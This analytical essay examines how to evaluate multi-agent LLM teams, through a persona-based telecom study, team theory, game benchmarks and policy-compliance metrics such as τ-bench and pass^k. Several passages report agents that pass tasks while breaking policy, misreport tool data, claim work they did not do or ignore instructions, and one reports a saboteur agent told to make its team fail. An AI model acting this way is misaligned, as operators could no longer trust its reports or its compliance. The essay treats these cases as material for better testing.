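### Optimality by a persona's own criteria

In the 2026 study, each persona comes with a list of criteria that describe an optimal output for that role. The Efficiency Maximizer's list includes "maximizes aggregate throughput" and "optimizes spectral efficiency". The judge reads the criteria, the agent's output and reasoning, and the relevant work of the agents before it. It then gives each criterion c a score s(o, c) between 0 and 1 for the output o. If persona p has k criteria, the normative score is their mean:

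N(o, p) = [s(o, c₁) + s(o, c₂) + … + s(o, cₖ)] / k.

An allocation that scores 0.9 on throughput and 0.7 on spectral efficiency would get 0.8 if these were the only two criteria.

On the first task, the planner and the coder averaged 0.81, the allocator 0.78, the analyser 0.68 and the coordinator 0.64. On the second, the planner and the coder improved by about 3%, while the allocator fell by 0.15 to 0.63, a 19% drop. The allocator's scores had a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.16, and each average covers 243 teams, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

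The cause of the fall is less certain. Nezami and colleagues attribute it to the second task's competing objectives and to GraphRAG, which they think finds the right specifications but does not help the allocator combine them. But the two tasks also differ in topic, and with only one task of each kind, there is no way to tell whether the number of objectives or the topic caused the fall. The planner also uses GraphRAG, yet its score rose. No agent ran with both retrieval methods, so the effect of retrieval cannot be separated from that of the agent's role. Running the allocator again with ordinary RAG would test the effect of retrieval directly.

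Nezami and colleagues also conclude that "frontier LLMs" lack the reasoning needed to handle several objectives at once. They tested only GPT-4o mini, so this conclusion may not hold for the models a network operator would choose now.

Comparisons between personas are harder to interpret because each persona has its own list of criteria. On the second task the Efficiency Maximizer averaged 0.77 and the Fairness-Oriented allocator 0.50. Nezami and colleagues infer that fairness conflicts with efficiency when resources are scarce. This may well be true, but the scores do not show it. A score of 0.50 means that the judge thought the Fairness-Oriented allocator half met *its own* criteria. Its plan might still have carried more traffic than the Efficiency Maximizer's.

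The same difficulty applies to the default personas. The default planner reached 0.92–0.95 on the second task, about 20% above the two specialised planners. It may have planned better, or its criteria may have been easier to satisfy.

To compare personas fairly, a tester could score every allocation against all three lists. Better still, the tester could use the requirements that apply to every team, such as each user's minimum speed and the utilisation target. A program can check many of these without a judge, and in simple cases it can also calculate the best achievable plan.

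### Keeping to guidelines

The prescriptive score measures whether the agent works as its persona prescribes. It has three parts, and each is the mean of the judge's scores on five guidelines. *Linguistic habits* (Π_L) concern how the agent writes. The Strategist coordinator, for instance, should use formal language and refer to long-term effects, while the Tactician should write urgent imperatives about present conditions. *Persona consistency* (Π_C) concerns how the agent behaves, so a coordinator with a minimalist persona violates it by producing an elaborate plan. *Ethical compliance* (Π_E) includes admitting uncertainty, protecting confidential data and staying within one's authority. The overall score gives them equal weight:

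Π = (Π_L + Π_C + Π_E) / 3.

Scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.92. The default planner scored 0.85 on the first task and 0.92 on the second, and the Strategist coordinator scored 0.83 on both. The default coordinator scored only 0.45 and 0.56, and the Tactician scored 0.49 on both. Agents generally did best on ethics and worst on language, which was also the weakest area for most models in PersonaGym.

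Guideline adherence and decision quality sometimes diverged. The default allocator's prescriptive score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 on the second task, even though the allocators' average normative score fell sharply. A single combined score would have hidden much of this difference.

The equal weights cause a similar problem within the prescriptive score, since a third of it depends on style. The Robust Implementer, a coder persona that emphasises defensive programming, fell from 0.74 to 0.58 between tasks. About half of that drop came from its language score, which fell by 25 points. An operator probably would not care whether the coder uses enough safety terminology if its program is safe.

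*MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises the general objection to averaging in its discussion of training role-playing models. Three answers that score (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) on three criteria have the same average but fail in different ways. If the criteria are language, consistency and ethics, the first answer is out of character, the second is unethical and the third fails on language. Nezami and colleagues report the three parts separately, and these scores are more useful than the average for deciding whether to deploy.

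### The repeated scores of 0.50

The analyser's Fast-Fail Auditor, a persona meant to reject faulty programs quickly, scored the same 0.50 for language, consistency and ethics on the first task. Nezami and colleagues report that the pattern persisted on the second. They interpret it as "complete persona abandonment" and cite it as evidence that testing can find incompatible personas before deployment.

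Models sometimes slip out of an assigned character. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who identified a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how firmly they remain in their default assistant persona. Movement along this direction predicts drift from that persona. But an agent that abandoned the auditor persona would probably not score exactly 0.50 on everything. Any careful agent would follow most of the ethical guidelines, and even the default coordinator, which had some of the lowest scores overall, scored 0.58 on ethics.

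The normative results are also evidence that the Fast-Fail Auditor did not abandon its role. It scored 24% higher than the other two analysers on its own optimality criteria, which would be surprising if it had stopped acting like an auditor.

It seems at least as likely that 0.50 was the judge's default, since a judge that cannot decide may well choose the midpoint of the scale. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) defines the middle score on its judges' five-point scale for persona consistency as "mixed, borderline, or genuinely uncertain". An analyser that stops at the first fault may write too little for a judge to assess its style. A scoring program might also enter 0.5 automatically when it cannot parse the judge's reply.

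Testers could distinguish these explanations with little effort by reading the judge's written justifications, then asking it to score an empty report and one written in an obviously wrong character. If the empty report gets three scores of 0.50 and the out-of-character report gets much lower ones, the pattern indicates missing evidence rather than a failed persona.

### What the behavioural measures capture

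The third part of the test is meant to examine behaviour that emerges when the agents interact, but most of its measures track a single agent or piece of work over time.

*Semantic distance* measures how much a text changes between rounds. An embedding model turns each version into a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two consecutive versions with vectors **a** and **b**, the distance is

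D = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖).

The distance between two vectors is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The coder's distance fell 40%, from 0.304 between the first and second runs to 0.181 between the second and third, while the allocator's fell only 7%. The coder also reached "perfect convergence" in 35% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the allocator.

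Nezami and colleagues use the same formula to measure the distance between the knowledge the planner retrieved and the state of the negotiation. This distance grew by 6.5% as negotiation continued, and it was 32.6% greater on the second task. The planner's background material apparently became less relevant as the discussion moved on. This result is more informative than the coder's convergence because it points to a specific fault in retrieval. The coder's convergence shows only that it stopped changing its program, which might be because the program was right or because the coder could not find an improvement.

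The *expansion ratio* concerns the concepts that an agent introduces and the user did not mention. It is the share of these that belong to nine technical domains, such as energy, traffic and programming:

r_exp = (new concepts within the nine domains) / (all new concepts).

The *drift ratio* is 1 − r_exp, so it adds no information. On the second task the coder's expansion ratio rose from 0.322 to 0.408, while the planner's fell from 0.327 to 0.266. By this measure, 73% of what the planner added was off topic. This figure may overstate the problem, because a sensible concept that is missing from the list of domains also counts as drift. The lowest drift ratio among these agents was about 0.6. Personas made almost no difference to either ratio.

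*Code quality* is the mean of four scores out of 100. It rose from 72.5 in the first run to 83.4 in the third:

| Component | Run 1 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Code structure | 74.1 | 81.0 |
| Runtime behaviour | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| Policy compliance | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Formal guarantees | 56.9 | 94.0 |
| Overall | 72.5 | 83.4 |

More than nine of the eleven points gained came from the formal guarantees component, which covers type safety, error handling and formal verification requirements. In the 2025 version of the system, the corresponding check looked for features such as type hints (labels for the kind of data a function expects) and error-handling code. A model can add these without changing what the program does when nothing goes wrong. Runtime behaviour, the component that most directly reflects how well the program works, did not improve.

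Policy compliance was 100 in every run, so it did not distinguish between runs. Either every program was compliant or the check was too lenient to detect a violation. The compliance score also raised the overall averages, which would have been 63.3 and 77.9 without it. A tester could test the check by inserting a forbidden function into a few programs and seeing whether it flags them.

The results do not include energy saved, traffic carried or users moved in a real or simulated network. An allocation that the judge scores as efficient might therefore waste energy, and a well-structured program might overload a cell.

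### How much a persona changes an agent

Nezami and colleagues measured the effect of each persona by comparing the agents' scores with those in a team where all five had the default persona. They averaged the differences over both tasks, in percentage points. The "behavioural" column here refers to code quality.

| Agent and persona | Normative | Prescriptive | Behavioural | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
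| Planner: Creative Thinker | −11.5 | −32.0 | +0.5 | −14.3 |
| Planner: Analytical Strategist | +0.2 | −1.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Coordinator: Strategist | +11.3 | +29.2 | +1.2 | +13.9 |
| Coordinator: Tactician | +20.0 | +0.8 | +1.5 | +7.5 |
| Allocator: Fairness-Oriented | +16.6 | −4.0 | −0.2 | +4.1 |
| Allocator: Efficiency Maximizer | +22.4 | +16.0 | −4.5 | +11.3 |
| Coder: Minimalist | +10.2 | −10.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
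| Coder: Robust Implementer | +1.7 | −14.5 | +1.5 | −3.8 |
| Analyser: Strict Assessor | −5.3 | −20.5 | −1.9 | −9.2 |
| Analyser: Fast-Fail Auditor | +11.4 | −29.2 | −0.6 | −6.1 |

The averages range from +13.9 for the Strategist to −14.3 for the Creative Thinker, in both cases mostly because of the prescriptive score. Code quality never changed by more than 4.5 points. The Efficiency Maximizer had both the largest normative gain and the largest loss of code quality. Personas therefore had a large effect on how well the agents matched their descriptions, but little effect on measured code quality.

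The Creative Thinker did well in the earlier study. In 2025, Nezami and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo and gave each agent two possible personas, which made 32 teams, and ran each team five times on five questions. They scored the teams mainly by the faults the analyser found in their code. By the fifth run, the three best teams all combined a Creative Thinker with a Fairness-Oriented allocator, and they averaged 60–63, compared with 28–32 for the worst teams. (The figures for the first run conflict, with a median of 1.0 but a lowest score reported as 5.) The two studies are not directly comparable because both the model and the measure changed, but their results for code agree reasonably well. In 2026, the Creative Thinker scored much lower on its own criteria and guidelines, while code quality rose by half a point.

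### Two accounts of the same scores

The table is hard to reconcile with what Nezami and colleagues write about the normative scores. They write that the default coder has the highest scores and that the Robust Implementer's are 28–32% lower. In the table, both alternatives score higher than the default coder, the Minimalist by 10.2 points and the Robust Implementer by 1.7.

Different baselines could explain this in principle. The text apparently averages each persona over all 81 teams per task that include it, while the table's baseline is the single all-default team for each task. If that team's coder did unusually badly, every other coder would look like an improvement.

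For the Robust Implementer to come out slightly ahead, though, the default coder in the all-default team must have scored about 30% lower than default coders in general. Coders averaged at least 0.81, so the gap is at least 0.24, while the standard deviation of all coders' scores was only about 0.10. One reason might be the default coordinator, which had low scores. The all-default team includes it, whereas two thirds of the other teams with a default coder have a different coordinator.

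Even so, the choice of baseline cannot be the whole explanation, because subtracting the same baseline from two scores leaves the difference between them unchanged. According to the text, the two alternative coordinators differ by 34 points, with the Strategist's prescriptive score at 0.83 on both tasks and the Tactician's at 0.49. In the table, they are 28.4 points apart (29.2 − 0.8).

The table may therefore use different teams on both sides, such as only those in which the other four agents kept their defaults. Each row would then compare one team with another on each task, and the result would depend heavily on luck. With a standard deviation of about 0.15, the allocator's average over two single runs would vary by about 10 points by chance, and the difference between two such averages by about 15. Most of the effects in the table are no larger than that. The other possibility is a mistake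 in one of the calculations.

The paper gives standard deviations for some scores but no margin of error for the effects in the table. Refinement rounds can't replace repeated runs because each round builds on the one before. Running the all-default team 20 or 30 times from the beginning would show how stable the baseline is.

### Effects on teammates

The study's best measure of interaction is the *cascading effect*, the change in other agents' results when one agent gets a new persona. Nezami and colleagues also calculate a system-wide effect, which is the average change over all five agents. The highest was +6.21 points, for the Strategist coordinator. The Strategist's own average rose by 13.9 points and those of its four teammates by 4.29 on average, so

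(13.9 + 4 × 4.29) / 5 = 6.21.

Nearly half of this comes from the Strategist's own improvement. The teammates' 4.29 points are a better measure of its influence on the team.

The distinction matters even more for the Efficiency Maximizer, whose average rose by 11.3 points while its four teammates lost an average of 1.25 points each. By the same formula, the system-wide effect is (11.3 − 4 × 1.25)/5, or about +1.3. A tester who looked only at that figure would approve a persona that made the rest of the team slightly worse.

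The Creative Thinker planner is at the other end of the range, with a system-wide effect of −0.74. The planner's loss of 14.3 points would by itself lower the average of the five agents by 2.86. Since the average fell by only 0.74, the other four must have gained about 2.65 points each on average. This is the opposite of what Nezami and colleagues warn about, which is that a badly matched persona can spread poor performance through the whole team.

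The same reasoning applies to the Strict Assessor, whose own average fell by 9.2 points. No persona had a system-wide effect below −0.74, so the Strict Assessor's teammates must have gained at least 1.4 points on average. The analyser works last and can affect the others only by sending work back. Strict checking may have helped them. But the team seemed to improve almost regardless of which agent changed, so the all-default team may also have had an unlucky run, with the other teams' results closer to normal. This would also help to explain the coder's puzzling gains.

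Nezami and colleagues report that the Strategist benefited 62.5% of the other agents and the Tactician 87.5%. There were only four other agents, so the percentages probably refer to eight comparisons (four teammates on two tasks), with five positive for the Strategist and seven for the Tactician. If positive and negative results were equally likely, at least five of eight would be positive more than a third of the time. At least seven would be positive only 3.5% of the time, but with ten personas there is a fair chance that at least one would reach seven by luck. The comparisons are also not independent, since they share a baseline.

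The judge may itself create some cascading effects, because when it scores the coder, its prompt also includes relevant work by earlier agents. A clearer plan from the coordinator could make the same program look better justified. To check this, a tester could take programs written under one coordinator, put the other coordinator's plan in the judge's prompt, and have the judge score them again. Any change in the scores would come from the judge rather than the coder.

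Despite these problems, personas quite plausibly affect teammates. The 2025 study measured how much the coder's output changed between runs, without using a judge's score. Two of the teams had a Minimalist coder and a default coordinator. The average distance between the coder's outputs was 0.38 in the team with a Creative Thinker planner and a default allocator, and 0.06 in the team with a default planner and a Fairness-Oriented allocator. The coder's stability therefore seems to have depended on its teammates.

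This comparison changes two teammates at once, and together the changes may have effects that neither has alone. The 2026 paper reports "fundamental incompatibilities", but its example is the Fast-Fail Auditor, a supposed mismatch between one agent and its own persona. Two personas that work well separately could still clash, for example if the planner favours experiments and the analyser rejects anything unfamiliar. The study's design is well suited to finding such clashes, because any two personas on different agents appear together in 27 of the 243 teams on each task. The researchers could compare those 27 teams with the rest without running new ones.

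## Measuring how far a team's decisions are from the best available

To work out how much energy a better plan would have saved a network operator, a tester needs a value for the team's plan and a value for the best plan available. A score against a persona's own criteria, such as 0.8, doesn't measure that saving. Decision theory defines both values, but they are much harder to calculate when several agents decide together and each sees only part of the situation.

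### Expected utility and regret

Expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, weights the utility U(o) of each possible outcome o by P(o | a), the probability that action a leads to it:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

*Regret* is the best achievable value minus the value obtained. If it is zero, no available action would have been better.

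In an invented example, a network has two radio cells with 100 resource blocks each. They carry loads of 30 and 40 blocks. A cell uses 200 W whenever it is on, plus 1 W for each block in use. With both cells on, the network uses 2 × 200 + 30 + 40 = 470 W. If one cell takes all the traffic and the other switches off, the network uses 200 + 70 = 270 W. If only power matters, a team that leaves both cells on has a regret of 470 − 270 = 200 W.

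Now suppose that demand may rise by 20%, which would bring the load to 84 blocks. If the operator has a firm rule that no cell may exceed 80% of its capacity, one cell cannot safely carry everything. Leaving both on is then the better of the two plans because it is the only one permitted, and its regret is zero. (How to test whether agents stay within such rules is a separate question.)

The result therefore depends on which constraints are firm. In the telecom study, the target was 60–80% and the ceiling was 90%. A single cell with 84 blocks would miss the target but stay under the ceiling. Leaving both cells on would also miss the target, because they would be only 30% and 40% full. If the operator treated the target as firm, neither plan would comply.

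If a constraint is not firm, the tester needs to know how bad a violation is. Suppose the rise has a 10% probability and the operator considers an overload as bad as using an extra X watts. Counting that penalty, the single-cell plan has an expected total of 0.9 × 270 + 0.1 × (284 + X) = 271.4 + 0.1X watts, compared with 0.9 × 470 + 0.1 × 484 = 471.4 watts for leaving both cells on. The single-cell plan is better as long as X is below 2,000.

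Regret also depends on which actions are listed as available. If the second cell can start up before the extra traffic arrives, the team can leave it off until then, for an expected power draw of 0.9 × 270 + 0.1 × 484 = 291.4 W. Leaving both cells on now then has a regret of 180 W, even with a firm ceiling.

A fair test compares the agents' decision with the best one they could have made on the information they had. If the logs later show that demand never rose, the test should not penalise a cautious team for wasting 200 W, because the agents could not have known that demand would stay flat.

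### What each member can know

In a team, that information differs between members. Suppose each cell has its own agent, which sees only that cell's load. Each load is now either 30 or 60, with equal probability and independently of the other, and the 80% ceiling is firm. One cell can carry both loads only if both are 30, which happens a quarter of the time. A planner who saw both loads would save 200 W in those cases, or 50 W on average.

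If the two agents cannot communicate, they cannot make this saving safely, because an agent with a load of 30 does not know whether its neighbour has room for that load. Their best joint policy is to leave both cells on. A team that does so has no regret, although it uses 50 W more on average than the planner would. If the agents can message each other, leaving both cells on has a regret of 50 W, because they could have compared loads.

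The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed *team theory* for problems like this, in which people share a goal but have different information and control different decisions. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) define a team's *information structure* as what each member observes, and its *team decision function* as what each member does with that information. The benchmark for a team is the highest expected payoff that any decision function can achieve under the team's information structure. The *value of communication* is how much this benchmark rises when the members exchange messages, which is 50 W for the two cells.

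A team's shortfall against a fully informed planner therefore has two parts:

planner's value − team's value = (planner's value − best joint policy's value) + (best joint policy's value − team's value).

Only better communication can reduce the first part, while better decisions can reduce the second, which is the team's regret. If a tester reports only the total, the developer cannot tell whether to work on communication or decisions.

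More communication does not always raise the benchmark. Groves and Radner studied a manager who shares out a scarce resource among enterprises, treating each decision maker as a computer to be programmed. If the manager announced a price and each enterprise replied once with its demand, the team could make decisions as good as if the enterprises had told the manager everything they knew. As the number of enterprises grew, the percentage loss compared with complete communication among all of them fell towards zero. These results rely on a quadratic form for the enterprises' output, so they may not apply to other teams.

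The optimum is a demanding standard for people too. *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* reports an exercise in which sixty executives recommended an information system for a hypothetical sugar plantation, and only 10% chose the optimal solution. A team of agents with considerable regret might still do better than the people it would replace, but testers would have to compare the two directly.

### Why the optimum is hard to compute

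Most teams make a series of decisions, and the standard model of this is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or DEC-POMDP. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. The actions together determine the team's expected reward and the probabilities of what happens next. A *local policy* assigns an action to every history of observations an agent might have, and a *joint policy* consists of one local policy for each agent. The fair benchmark is the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

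The number of joint policies grows extremely fast. Suppose two agents each make one of two observations at every step and then take one of two actions. Over three steps, an agent can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories, so it has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 local policies. The pair has 2²⁸ joint policies, or about 268 million. With a fourth step, the number rises to 2⁶⁰, about a billion billion.

Some methods are faster than checking every policy, but they cannot remove the difficulty in general. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; the result dates from the early 2000s) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a fixed number of steps, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, whereas exponential time is enough for a single agent.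 If the process has no fixed end, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that even a team that decides only once faces an NP-hard problem in general.

These results describe the worst case, and some teams are easier to analyse. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem becomes NP-complete if the agents' observations together reveal the full state and no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they see. If the agents instantly share everything they observe, a tester can treat them as one agent. For a team such as the shop's, though, missing data would probably become an obstacle long before computing time did. Nobody has figures for how likely each customer is to be lying, or how much the shop loses when it offends an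 honest one.

A tester may still be able to calculate the result a fully informed planner would achieve, which no team can beat. If the agents come within 3% of that result, they are also within 3% of the best they could have done with the information they had. If they fall far short, the tester cannot tell whether they decided badly or lacked information.

### Substitutes for a computed optimum

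A tester can shrink the problem until a program can solve it exactly. Ten cells have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of on and off, so a program can check them all and calculate the team's regret in watts. But a small instance may not reveal how a large team behaves, as the naming game showed. The program also optimises only what the tester included. If the tester left out the fact that a hospital depends on the second cell, a team that switches that cell off will appear to have made the best decision.

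Another option is to have a model judge score the plan against written criteria, as in the telecom study. Criteria can cover qualities that have no formula, such as whether an explanation would help an engineer. But a judge given a persuasive case for leaving both cells on may never evaluate the alternative. Averaging the scores can also favour a forbidden plan. Suppose the single-cell plan scores 1.0 for energy and 0.5 for spare capacity, while the two-cell plan scores 0.4 and 1.0. The averages are 0.75 and 0.70, so the single-cell plan ranks first even though it breaks the 80% ceiling.

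A tester can also compare the team with its best single member. This needs no model of the problem and helps the tester decide whether the team is worth its cost. However, a team can match its best member and still be wrong if all its members share an error. The comparison is also not useful when no member could do the job alone, as with the two cell agents.

### Teams that dilute their best member

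*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, used the last of these comparisons. The agents had no assigned roles and discussed a problem for four rounds before taking a majority vote.

Some of the tasks came from research on human groups. In one, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and in another they did the same for a fire on a yacht. In a third, they ranked four candidates for student president. The error is the sum of the distances between each item's position in the team's ranking and its correct position. The main tests used teams of four agents, with all four running Claude 3.5 Haiku, all four running GPT-4o-mini, or two running each. In one version, only one agent received the information behind the correct ranking.

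On the Moon task, this expert had an average error of 14.8 alone, but its team had an error of about 25. Telling the other agents who the expert was did not help, even though the prompt instructed them to start from the expert's ranking and avoid compromise. When all four agents had the expert's information, the error was only 16.2, so discussion by itself did little harm.

Pappu and colleagues think the uninformed agents treated the expert's view as one opinion among several. In one conversation, the expert explained that a heating unit should not move up the list because spacesuits control temperature, and a teammate proposed eighth place as a compromise. A model labelled such moves, and its labels matched human annotators' labels 94% of the time on a sample of conversations. On the Moon and student president tasks, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert, with correlations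 of 0.55 and 0.69, and teams whose members deferred more did better. The yacht task showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant. The gap between team and expert also grew as team size increased from two agents to eight.

The same habit of compromise may protect a team from sabotage by limiting any one member's influence. In a separate experiment without an expert, one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to make the team fail, yet the results barely got worse. But the experiment had only three runs per condition, and a saboteur who made small, plausible changes might be harder to resist than one who argued for the worst possible list.

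Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Their abstract reports losses of up to 41.1% compared with the expert. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Team | Team told who the expert is | Best member | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
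| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The 41.1% figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam. At least one member was right on 47.5% of the questions, while the team was right on 28.0%, so the relative shortfall is (47.5 − 28.0)/47.5. The best member, GPT-5, was right on 29.0%, only one percentage point more than the team. MATH-500 is the only benchmark on which the team did much worse than its best member.

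The "at least one right" figure is not a fair benchmark in team theory's sense. If four agents guess at random between four options, at least one will be right 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% of the time, but no policy could identify which one. The teams that knew who the expert was beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose an expert for each question, which nobody could do in deployment.

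Discussion helped on the hardest questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a plain majority vote scored 14%, while the discussing team scored 28%, nearly as much as GPT-5 alone. The evidence that teams dilute expertise is therefore much stronger for the ranking tasks than for the benchmarks, probably in part because agents can compromise between fifth and eleventh place, but not between options A and C. If so, a team is likely to dilute expertise more when it sets a budget or a price than when it picks from a list.

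### Games with known solutions

Games give testers problems whose solutions they can calculate. The usual reference point is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator of two-player card games with betting. Because the games are new, a model is very unlikely to have memorised their solutions. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a perfect player can guarantee at least a certain average result, called the value of the game. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches across 50 games, and the researchers found exact equilibria for 27 of the games. On these, the strongest models achieved the value of the game and weaker ones fell short of it. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as wide on the eight hardest games as on all 50. A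 tester who uses only games small enough to solve may therefore underestimate the differences between models. These matches also test how an agent reasons against an opponent, which may not predict how well it works with teammates.

*PyGAAMAS*, a set of tests from the French computer science laboratory LIRIS, includes a simple game in which an agent must predict another's choice. Player 2 always does better with A than with B. Player 1 earns 15 from X and 0 from Y if Player 2 chooses A, but 5 from X and 10 from Y if Player 2 chooses B. Player 1 should therefore expect A and play X. GPT-4.5 did so every time. The testers then raised the payoff for Y against B from 10 to 40, which does not affect the right answer, and GPT-4.5 never chose X unless the prompt spelled out more of the reasoning. The model is old, but the method is still useful because testers can change the numbers in a problem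 without changing its solution, and see whether the agent's decision changes.

The same project measured whether agents invest consistently as prices change. GPT-4.5 had a perfect score, while people in an earlier study averaged about 0.95. But consistency is a weak standard, because an agent that split its money equally whatever the prices would also get a perfect score.

Of these tests, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a homogeneous team. Copies of one model, each told that the others were copies, made a single choice each without communicating. The score is 0 if their joint payoff equals that of the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 if it is the best possible and −1 if it is the worst possible. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of game. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 when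 the players had to choose different actions, probably because copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice.

Beating the worst equilibrium is a modest achievement, since a game may also have better ones. In one example, two agents both choose A and receive 3 and 2. This beats the equilibrium in which they randomise and average 1.2 each, but it is also an equilibrium. Larger groups often did worse than even the worst equilibrium. In teams of two or three agents with three possible actions each, most models scored below zero in most types of game. The researchers left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna because of the cost, so this result covers only models of up to 14 billion parameters.

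Each agent had instructions to maximise its own reward, but the score measured the joint payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, regardless of what the other does. An agent that follows its instructions will therefore defect, and two such agents score 0. A low score may therefore mean that the agents followed their instructions.

A high joint payoff is not always desirable either. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tended to cooperate when they could, both when sharing network resources and in a game where competing firms choose how much to produce. An operator may want agents to cooperate over a shared network, but firms that cooperate to limit production can raise prices for their customers. A tester therefore has to decide whose utility to count before calculating regret.

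## Measuring whether agents keep to their guidelines

A team can reach the best available result by a method its operator has forbidden, so a tester also has to score how the agents worked. The score depends heavily on which guidelines it covers and how the tester combines them.

### Why an average misleads

Guidelines for agents fall into roughly four kinds. *Style guidelines* cover how an agent writes, such as its tone and the length of its replies. *Working methods* prescribe steps, such as reading the order history before deciding on a refund. *Role boundaries* reserve decisions for particular agents, such as a rule that the triage agent may not promise anyone money. *Hard prohibitions* forbid an action regardless of its benefits, such as paying more than £50 without a person's approval.

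An agent can make up for a curt message with a polite one, but politeness does not reverse an unapproved payment. An average treats the two breaches as equal. If the refund agent has ten guidelines and keeps nine, it scores 0.9 whether it forgot to greet the customer or paid out £5,000 without approval. (In the telecom study, style made up a third of the adherence score.)

The average also does not show how breaches are distributed across runs. Suppose one team breaks one of its ten guidelines in every run, while another breaks all ten in one run out of ten and none in the rest. Both teams have an average adherence of 0.9. The *violation-free rate*, the share of runs in which no agent breaks any guideline, is 0% for the first team and 90% for the second.

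A clean run means little if the guideline never applied. If only five of 100 test claims exceed £50, an agent that ignores the approval rule completely still has 95 clean runs. The tester should therefore also report breaches as a share of the occasions when the guideline applied, here five out of five.

### Successful runs that break the rules

Many tests of agents score only the final result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has a language model play the customer of an airline or an online shop and gives the agent tools and a written policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the correct final state. This check is objective and easy to run, but it misses any breach that does not show up in the database. *PROBE* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that quotes an itinerary without disclosing the fare class and the cancellation terms.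 The customer may still get the right flight, and a filter for harmful content would not flag the text.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this happens. Instead of averaging scores, they counted a successful run only if it passed six pass/fail gates. Four gates concern integrity and check whether the agent's actions complied with the policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it had done what it claimed, and whether the data it reported matched what its tools returned. The other two concern service and check whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered direct questions. With GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as agents, between 27% and 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes failed at least one gate.

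Not all of these were breaches of policy, since an unanswered question was enough to fail a run. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues also found flaws in the benchmark, such as task definitions that omit legitimate solutions. Even so, the lower figure of 27% is high enough that a tester should not infer compliance from success.

A violation-free rate can also be too strict. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect score on *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench in which the simulated customer can also take actions. In 128 of 140 runs by Claude, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. The violation-free rate for these runs is below 9%, largely because of a formatting rule that probably made no difference to the customer. In eleven other cases agents did arithmetic themselves instead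 of using the calculator tool, which is riskier because an error could go unnoticed.

It makes sense to calculate the violation-free rate over hard prohibitions and role boundaries only, report working methods separately, and average adherence only for the style guidelines.

### Consistency over repeated trials

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of how consistent an agent is, called *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all of k independent trials succeed. If an agent complies in 90% of trials, it complies in all of eight with probability

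0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

The similarly named *pass@k* is the probability that *at least one* of k trials succeeds, which is over 99.99% for the same agent. It suits tasks where someone can pick the best of several attempts, but a customer gets only one attempt.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c and works out what share of the possible selections of k runs contains only successes:

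pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With seven successes in eight runs, pass^4 is 35/70, or 0.5. The tester then averages the result over all tasks.

That last step matters because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent with an average success rate of 90% has a pass^8 of 43% if it succeeds 90% of the time on every task, but a pass^8 of 90% if it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. The developer can find and fix the failing task in the second case, but in the first, failures could occur on any task.

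In 2024, Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of their tasks and had a pass^8 below 25% on the shop tasks. Newer models do better. *PolicyGuide* (2026) gives results for GPT-5.4 on the airline and shop tasks, both as a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and tool use, and with methods meant to improve compliance. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on changes to data in simulated products and gives no credit for a partly correct change. The last column of the table below shows what pass^k would be if every task were equally hard.

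| Test and agent | One trial | All trials succeed | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4, plain | 64.0% | 46.0% (4 trials) | 16.8% |
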